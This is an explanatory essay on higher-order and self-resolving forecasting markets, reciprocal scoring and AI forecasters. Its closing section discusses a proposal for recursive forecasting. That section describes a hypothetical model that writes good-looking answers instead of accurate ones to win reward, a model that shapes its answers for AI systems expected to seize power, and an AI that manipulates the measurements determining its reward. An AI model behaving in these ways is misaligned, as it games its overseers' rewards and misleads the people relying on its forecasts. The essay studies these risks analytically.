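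Millwood also objected that markets about markets are easier to manipulate than markets about events. Suppose a market stands at 40%, which is the true chance, and a manipulator holds 10,000 contracts in a second market that pays the first one's closing price. Just before the close, he buys 2,000 shares in the first market at an average of 45 cents, which drives its price to 50%. He can expect to lose 5 cents on each share, or $100, but the second market pays him an extra 10 cents on each contract, or $1,000. Part of Millwood's worry was that anyone relying on the first market would then see a worse forecast.

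Markets on short-term Bitcoin prices have a similar weakness, since they settle on a price taken from outside the market. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, cites evidence consistent with traders manipulating prices during the settlement window. Organisers can make this harder by settling on the average price over several weeks, or on the price at a random moment. Informed traders can also sell to the manipulator at the inflated price if they have time.

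Gooen agreed that higher-order markets create feedback loops that are hard to predict. He thought they could also make markets more reliable in some ways, though he didn't say how. He guessed that finding useful designs would take a lot of experimentation. Millwood made the point about resale two days later, and Gooen didn't answer it.

Even before Millwood's objections, Gooen had doubted that a string of separate questions was the best approach. When another reader asked what he would do instead, he suggested keeping one question open and paying people whenever the later aggregate agrees with their earlier forecasts. The payments could come at any time and reward forecasts made any length of time earlier. He thought this would have a very similar effect to asking separate questions.

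The weaknesses are similar too. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 20%, the crowd says 40%, and she expects the crowd to reach 35% by the next payment. She does best by entering 35%. If the payment were ten years away, she might expect the crowd to reach 20% by then and enter her true belief, but she would have to wait ten years for her reward.

### Reciprocal scoring

Some questions never resolve, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. For such questions, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* to pay forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. They recruit people with strong track records, divide them into two groups that don't communicate, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast.

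People may agree on an easy answer. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium, meaning that if all three give it, nobody gains by changing their forecast alone. But suppose everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer. The others must then do it too to win the prize.

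That argument covers lazy forecasters, but careful ones can also converge on the wrong number. Suppose a public model predicts 100,000 deaths. A forecaster's own research points to 200,000, and she trusts the two equally, so her honest forecast is 150,000. She expects other people's research to point to 150,000 on average. They will combine that with the public model, so she expects their honest forecasts to average 125,000, and to match them she should say 125,000 too. If they reason the same way, she should go lower still, and the only stable result is for everyone to repeat the public model's 100,000.

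Karger and colleagues avoid this in their formal model by assuming that forecasters start without any shared estimate. They also assume that forecasters care somewhat about the truth for its own sake. If the forecaster in the example and everyone else cared equally about the truth and the prize, she would say about 133,000. That is better than 100,000 but still too close to the public model.

The paper discusses private information. Suppose a forecaster finds an untranslated article and thinks each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it too. The chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so she has good reason to use it. This reasoning holds only if whoever finds the article also persuades enough teammates to move the median.

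Karger and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, 1,284 online participants made forecasts in early June 2021 about ten outcomes on 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which were offered $100 prizes for accuracy, for closeness to a panel of superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments), or by lottery. On the main measure, where lower numbers are better, the median score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the accuracy group did somewhat better than the panel group, at −0.61 against −0.51.

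This is good evidence that people work about as hard to predict experts as to predict events. It is weaker evidence about reciprocal scoring itself, because the 17 superforecasters in the study were competing for accuracy prizes. Two groups paid only to match each other would have no direct incentive to be accurate.

The second study did use two such groups. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks predicting American deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 that year.

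The teams' agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because they were paid to agree and both could read the same epidemiological models. The forecasts for the scenario without new policies are more informative because they can be checked. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, while the actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and about 317,000 for 2021 by late September. Without a comparison group rewarded for accuracy, nobody can tell whether the scoring contributed to these errors or the pandemic was just hard to predict.

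Later research supported the teams' view that bans on large gatherings did relatively little. It found weaker support for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. In a follow-up survey, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their true beliefs by 15% on average.

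### Self-resolving markets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market meant to encourage honest forecasts by comparing them with the forecast of someone who knows more. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and each make one of their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on the final forecast.

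If $q_{t-1}$ is the forecast a trader finds, $q_t$ is her own and $r$ is the final one, she receives

$$r\ln\frac{q_t}{q_{t-1}}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q_t}{1-q_{t-1}}.$$

This is her improvement in cross-entropy, a measure of how well one probability matches another. If she raises the forecast from 40% to 60%, she gains 0.16 if the final forecast is 70% and loses 0.16 if it is 30%. She gains nothing by repeating the 40%, so if everyone copies the first forecast, the market pays only the flat fee.

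The final trader has seen every earlier forecast and has information of her own, so her forecast can stand in for the truth. Because the market closes at random, nobody knows in advance who she will be. Traders close to the end get the flat fee because they could otherwise gain by misleading her. Two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two uncertain ones, so these traders would have a reason to exaggerate. An earlier trader's exaggeration has almost no effect on the final forecast if enough independent information arrives in between.

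The number of later traders needed depends on how much each one knows. Suppose every trader has an independent clue that points the right way 70% of the time. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 45 later traders are enough to guarantee that the final forecast a trader expects is within one percentage point of her true belief, whatever she reports. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the number rises to 149. The formula gives a conservative estimate, so fewer may be enough. Needing so many could be a serious drawback, because in a market that averages 85 traders, with flat fees for the last 45, each trader has a 41% chance of receiving a payment that doesn't depend on her forecast.

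Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium, so a trader who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Traders must be rational and indifferent to risk, and they must agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the answer were yes and if it were no. Different evidence must lead to different forecasts, so that later traders can work out what earlier ones knew. Each trader's evidence must be independent of the others' given the true answer, and it can't be extremely weak or extremely strong.

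Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions. If ten traders have read the same article and each treats the others' forecasts as new evidence, they will count the article ten times. The usual honesty guarantee for ordinary markets also assumes independence, but forecasts there are eventually scored against the outcome, while here they are scored against the final trader's forecast, which may contain the same mistake. The model also gives traders their evidence for free, so it can't show whether the payments would lead anyone to do research.

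The random ending helps against manipulation. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a critical blog post, points out that if a tenth of the traders are manipulators, the chance that one of them makes the final forecast is only about one in ten. It is easier to assume that the other traders are honest if there is some chance that the actual outcome will determine the payments. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) notes that opening the market to anyone is also difficult. The design needs later traders to bring new information, and one person using 45 accounts would add very little.

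### Experiments with markets that settle on their own price

Srinivasan and colleagues called for experiments with their design. The closest laboratory evidence comes from a simpler design that pays traders according to the market's closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, suggest that traders in such a market will take the question at face value, because it is the only thing they all have in common. The market might instead work like the stock market as the economist John Maynard Keynes described it, a beauty contest in which judges try to guess what the other judges will choose.

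They tested this with six people and ten virtual urns of black and white balls. For each urn, three people traded in an ordinary market, which paid according to the true share of black balls, and the other three traded in a self-resolving market. Everyone saw the same five random draws, and the markets closed at an unannounced time. The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones.

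Almost all of that difference comes from one urn, which held 28% black balls although the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that urn, the errors are about 0.013 and 0.014. Traders in the self-resolving markets also read in their instructions that the price reflected the market's judgment of the draws, which may have encouraged them to answer the question as asked. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) later compared the two kinds of market and again found practically equal accuracy. Both results are evidence against the idea that self-resolving markets must turn into beauty contests. But traders in an urn market get fresh, simple evidence and trade for only minutes, whereas traders in a market about 2050 might go years without new evidence.

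Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams also point to the stock market as a successful market that pays through its own prices. But a share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits, which weakens the comparison. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a sceptical survey, describes a self-resolving market as a bubble with no fundamental value. It also discusses markets on Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychology experiments. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The traders had expected the real results to decide their payments, so this case isn't evidence for self-resolving markets.

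Yiling Chen, one of the designers of the 2023 mechanism, has since worked on a version that relies less on opinion. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market where traders submit evidence as well as forecasts, and which settles once a set number of items has arrived. Its main example is which of two language models is better at a task, where each item is a test question and its answer. The outcome is a random draw that favours the model with more correct answers, so no trader can change the result much by withholding a few questions. However, the worse model can win the draw. If one model answers 70% of the questions correctly and the other 40%, the better model might win 95% of the time or only 57%, depending on a setting that the organiser chooses. The 57% setting gives traders less reason to hide evidence, but makes the result a much poorer guide to which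 model is better.

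## Higher-order forecasting when the forecasters are AI systems

Gooen acknowledged that higher-order questions require a large base of ordinary ones. Each ordinary question also requires forecasts good enough to be worth predicting. People have rarely supplied both enough questions and good enough forecasts, and many questions on existing platforms attract few or no forecasters. AI systems built on large language models can now write questions, forecast them repeatedly and resolve them.

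Once that base exists, second-order questions take almost no work to resolve. If a system updates 1,500 forecasts every Monday, software can resolve 1,500 questions of the form "What will this forecast be next Monday?" each week by looking up the new numbers.

### What Gooen expected in 2024

In *Scorable Functions*, Gooen proposed that forecasters submit a short computer program instead of a number. He published the idea on 21 May 2024, the day before his post on higher-order forecasts. In his simplest example, a forecaster gives event X a 90% chance of happening in 2024, and wants her forecast to fall to 10% by December if X still hasn't happened. Instead of lowering it by hand each week, she submits a function of the date, and the platform calculates her forecast on request.

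A function like this already implies a second-order forecast. By the rule about averages, she can't expect her forecast to fall on average, so she must think X will probably happen early. If $q$ is the chance that the question is still open in December, with her forecast at 10%, then $(1-q) + 0.1q = 0.9$, so $q$ is about 11%.

Another of Gooen's examples is an explicitly second-order function that would take a level of tension between the United States and Russia and predict what Metaculus's forecast for the use of nuclear weapons before 2030 would be on a chosen date. He also imagined higher-order functions that estimate how well calibrated other functions are. One reader objected that most forecasters rely on intuition, which is hard to write as code. A reply described giving a version of the reader's example to QURI's AI tool, which produced a usable function.

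A month later, in *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting*, Gooen argued that language models could automate almost every step of forecasting, though not always cheaply or well. He expected the result to differ from a tournament. People could request forecasts when they needed them, and formal resolution would no longer be necessary as an incentive because a trained model can forecast without a prize.

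He also suggested using standardised AI judges for subjective questions. A platform could ask whether a specified AI system, averaged over 20 runs, will classify a project as a failure, instead of asking whether people will generally consider it one in 2026. Forecasters could test the system's rulings in advance by giving it made-up news. This would make the judge much more predictable than the human reviewer in Gooen's 2018 design, but not necessarily more accurate. A fixed system also goes out of date. Gooen expected GPT-4 to be worse in 2030 than in 2024 at forecasting the following year's GDP, even with web search.

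Being able to rerun a forecaster also makes some second-order questions unnecessary. Anyone can find out today how event B would change a fixed model's forecast for X by telling the model that B has happened. The remaining uncertainty is about what news will arrive. Someone could generate many possible versions of next month's news, run the model on each, and use the spread of its answers as a second-order forecast. This stops working if the platform replaces the model in the meantime.

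A later comment under *Scorable Functions*, probably by Gooen, says its author had become "much less enamored" with the code-based format because people would simply ask a language model when they needed a forecast. On 19 June 2026, Gooen announced that QURI was moving into maintenance mode, citing limited computing budgets and his concern that powerful AI might arrive soon. QURI will also formally close Foretold, which hosted the Van Nostrand experiment.

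### Writing and resolving questions automatically

The most detailed test of automatic question writing comes from FutureSearch, a company that offers AI forecasts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents with web access to draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI system could resolve it. The team kept only the questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

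Three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro then looked up each answer. A fourth agent, built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, served as a tiebreaker on the 131 questions where the first three disagreed.

To measure the automated system's errors, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions. The system had given the wrong yes-or-no answer to two. Three others had no valid answer and should have been annulled, but the system annulled only one. Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions need annulment (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the system resolves 4.9% wrongly (1.6% to 9.8%).

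Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. The comparison probably favors the automated system, because its questions ran for at most three months, while Metaculus questions can run for years, leaving more time for problems to arise. Outside forecasters also rated 149 of the generated questions. They rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and considered another 25 trivial or uninteresting.

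Checking by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question, so resolving all 1,499 that way would take about 325 hours. For most purposes, it is reasonable to accept a 5% error rate to avoid that work.

The agents had the most trouble showing that something obscure had *not* happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Answering it properly means searching a database, but the Gemini agents relied on ordinary search results and so got it wrong.

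A forecaster scored by such a system is predicting the system's answer, as in an evaluation-based question. If the system gives the wrong yes-or-no answer 2% of the time, regardless of the truth, someone who thinks a disaster has a 1% chance of happening should forecast about 3%, triple their own estimate. The same error rate would barely change a forecast for a close election.

More capable models did better on the generated questions. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.179 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always forecasting 29%, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have given a score of about 0.207. Skill therefore improves scores on these questions, and a platform would need that to be true before it could usefully ask about the forecasts themselves.

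For 500 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues also had an AI agent write three to five related questions, forecast those, and pass the results to the main forecaster. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Some of the gain may have come from newer information, because the research on the related questions took place two days later.

This experiment suggests a way to answer one of Gooen's harder questions, how valuable it is to forecast something. A platform could run the main forecaster with and without a related forecast, then compare its accuracy in the two cases across many resolved questions. Unlike a person, who can't forget a forecast after seeing it, a model can start again without it.

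Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, argued that the leading AI models of the time weren't ready to replace human question writers. Like FutureSearch, Adler has a commercial interest in the debate, since he writes questions for a living and Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, publishes his newsletter.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

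In a tournament from January to April 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the best AI bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. Both teams answered the same 99 questions, and the professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question. The 95% interval ranged from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points.

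On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A 20-point deficit therefore means the bots typically gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By spring 2026, the difference was about 1%.

Nine of the ten Pros earned more total points than any single bot. Combining a few bots seemed to help, but adding more than ten made the team worse, because the additional bots were less accurate. Large numbers of easily produced forecasts therefore don't improve accuracy in the way that forecasts from many independent people might. Bots that run on the same models and read the same news will share mistakes. This is a particular problem for self-resolving markets, where each later trader is supposed to bring new information.

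By the middle of 2026, the difference was even harder to see. In the spring Metaculus Cup, which was open to people and bots, humans took the first two places and a bot came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concludes that the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere. It estimates from past trends that the best bots will catch up with the Pros around the end of 2026. Several people in the field thought those trends understated the bots' progress.

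The same article shows how cheap AI forecasts have become. Its author asked FutureSearch's system for the chance that the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. The system answered 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. At $8 each, forecasting all 1,499 of Bosse and colleagues' questions once would cost about $12,000.

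Agreement about 2040 is weaker evidence than a good tournament score, since the forecasters may have relied on the same public information. The two AI systems also gave roughly similar probabilities, 1% and 2.2%, for a US–China treaty to slow AI development with cryptographic checks on data centres. The article's author supports such a treaty and didn't accept these forecasts. He argued that the question was too unlike those anyone had tested the systems on, but admitted that this objection looked bad. No one can settle the dispute quickly, because the track records cover mostly short-term questions.

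### Using the crowd's forecast as a target

If outcomes take too long to arrive, a developer can instead train or tune a model to match a good forecast. This also requires less data. If independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, it takes about 340 outcomes before a forecaster who always says 70% can expect to beat one who always says 60% by two standard errors. If a crowd has already arrived at the correct 70%, a single comparison with its forecast shows which forecaster is closer.

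A model trained to match the crowd's forecasts may learn the crowd's mistakes. If the crowd forecasts 40% and the true chance is 30%, a model that also forecasts 40% gets a perfect score against the crowd. Its expected Brier score against actual outcomes would be 0.22, which is worse than the 0.21 expected from a forecast of 30%. Crowd forecasts are most useful as a target when the model is worse than the crowd, and they start to limit its accuracy as it catches up.

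Metaculus used an automated method to tune a prompt for GPT-4.1. The tuned prompt did better than the original when Metaculus compared their forecasts with the community prediction. But it did worse on about 350 live questions in autumn 2025, averaging +2.76 points per question while the original averaged +4.71.

Metaculus suggested several explanations, none of which it has tested. The community predictions might have been out of date, or the tuning questions might have differed from those in the tournament. The prompt may have been tuned using scores for single forecasts, while the live bots combined several. Or the prompt may have become better at predicting what people believe rather than what will happen.

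The gap of about two points could also be luck. In the spring 2026 tournament, the leading Metaculus bots' average scores had margins of error of about three or four points over a similar number of questions. Comparing two bots on the same questions would be less noisy, though. A GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh of 65 Metaculus bots in that tournament, although it may have used a different prompt. The autumn result is a warning, but it doesn't show that a crowd forecast is always a bad target.

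### Recursive forecasting

Forecasters in a chain can avoid copying the crowd if the final reward depends on the outcome. In April 2026, Arun proposed such a chain for AI models in *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He credits most of the ideas to a collaborator, Alex. The method resembles the chained markets for human traders, but the difficulty here is how developers train models.

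Arun imagines a model called Requiem that developers have always rewarded soon after it answers. If a question resolved within about a month, the reward depended on accuracy. If it took longer, a second model graded how good the answer looked. Requiem may therefore have learned to answer a question that resolves in three months with something that looks good, even though it could give an accurate answer. Arun calls a model that mainly seeks near-term reward a "myopic fitness-seeker".

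In his example, the developers want a forecast on 7 August for an election on 7 November. They replace the single question with a chain:

- On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say on 7 September.
- On 7 September, it predicts what it will say on 7 October. The developers reward the August answer according to how close it came to this one.
- On 7 October, it predicts who will win, and this forecast determines the reward for September.
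- On 7 November, the election result determines the reward for October.

The October forecast is first-order, the September one second-order and the August one third-order. Each earns a reward within a month, so a model that optimizes only for the near term still has an incentive to forecast well.

Arun compares this with temporal-difference learning, a standard method for training an AI system to estimate how good its situation is. The update rule is

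$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,].$$

Here $s$ is the current state, such as 7 August, and $s'$ is the next one, 7 September. $V$ is the model's estimate, $r$ is any immediate reward from the world, $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. In the election example, $r$ is 0 before the result and $\gamma$ is 1, so the rule moves each forecast part of the way towards the next. With an August forecast of 50%, a September forecast of 60% and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the August estimate moves to 51%.

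Training alone passes the outcome back to earlier forecasts slowly. Suppose Requiem makes the same mistake at every stage in a series of similar elections. The first result corrects only its October forecast. The September forecast starts to improve in the second election, when it is trained toward a better October forecast, and the August forecast starts to improve in the third.

Arun therefore relies mainly on incentives, which could work before any such training. If the August model can predict a mistake in September, an equally capable September model should be able to detect it too, and would lose reward by making it. The same argument applies in October, when the reward depends on the election result. So the best strategy at every step is to forecast the election honestly. The developers would explain this reasoning to the model.

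Some errors enter the chain of forecasts only once. If the model isn't good at forecasting elections, the October forecast will be poor, but the earlier forecasts don't make it worse. The same is true if the model is inclined to make only its final forecast of the election optimistic.

Errors compound if the model prefers higher numbers every time it answers and knows that its later versions do too. Arun represents this as a small bonus for a higher forecast, added to the expected reward. Let $m$ be the model's honest expectation of the next forecast and $b$ the size of the bonus. With a Brier-style reward, it chooses $p$ to maximise

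$$-(p-m)^2 + bp,$$

which gives $p = m + b/2$. If $b$ is 0.1 and the honest forecast is 40%, the model will say 45% in October, 50% in September and 55% in August.

With a logarithmic reward, the answer is $p = m + bp(1-p)$. When the probability is small, each step multiplies the forecast by about $1/(1-b)$, here 1.11, so a 1% chance would grow to about 3.5% over 12 steps. This is the exponential growth Arun describes, although it slows as the forecast rises.

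Training works against this kind of bias because the bias produces a visible error at every link. In the Brier example, the model forecasts 55% in August but only 50% in September, so it loses reward. The bias can grow with each added link, but developers can also use the error there to correct it.

Arun reports no experiment, and Requiem is hypothetical. The bots in Metaculus's spring tournament came close to the Pros on questions that resolved within a few months, which suggests that the models behind them weren't merely writing impressive answers to short-term questions. A useful test would need questions that take longer to resolve, or a model that developers had deliberately trained to neglect such questions.

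The method also has demanding requirements, including a final reward that the developers can trust. If a model expects AI systems to seize power and take control of its rewards, it may give the answers it expects those systems to reward. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that resolve well before any such takeover.

A less dramatic failure is a bad measurement. Suppose developers ask which method will be best at detecting dangerous AI behaviour, and plan to judge the methods on models they have trained to misbehave. The forecaster is then rewarded for naming the method that does best on these artificial cases, even if it would miss real ones.

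The forecast also mustn't have much effect on the outcome. In one of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a shared system whether their competitors will remain cautious. It predicts that most will speed up, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the prediction comes true. The system earns its reward even though a different forecast might have led to a better result. Any influential forecaster has this problem, but it gets worse if the same AI system can act in the world between its forecasts.

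Arun also doesn't think developers should train another AI system to produce good recursive forecasts about itself. That system could learn to manipulate the measurements that determine the final reward, much as a trader might push up the price used to settle a second market.

Finally, the model has to believe the developers will carry out the plan. If it thinks the question is only a test and no reward will follow, it may go back to writing whatever looks good. Developers would need a record of keeping such promises. But Arun suggests the method might work almost as well if the model expects a reward only some of the time, as the forecasters do in Gooen's 2018 design.
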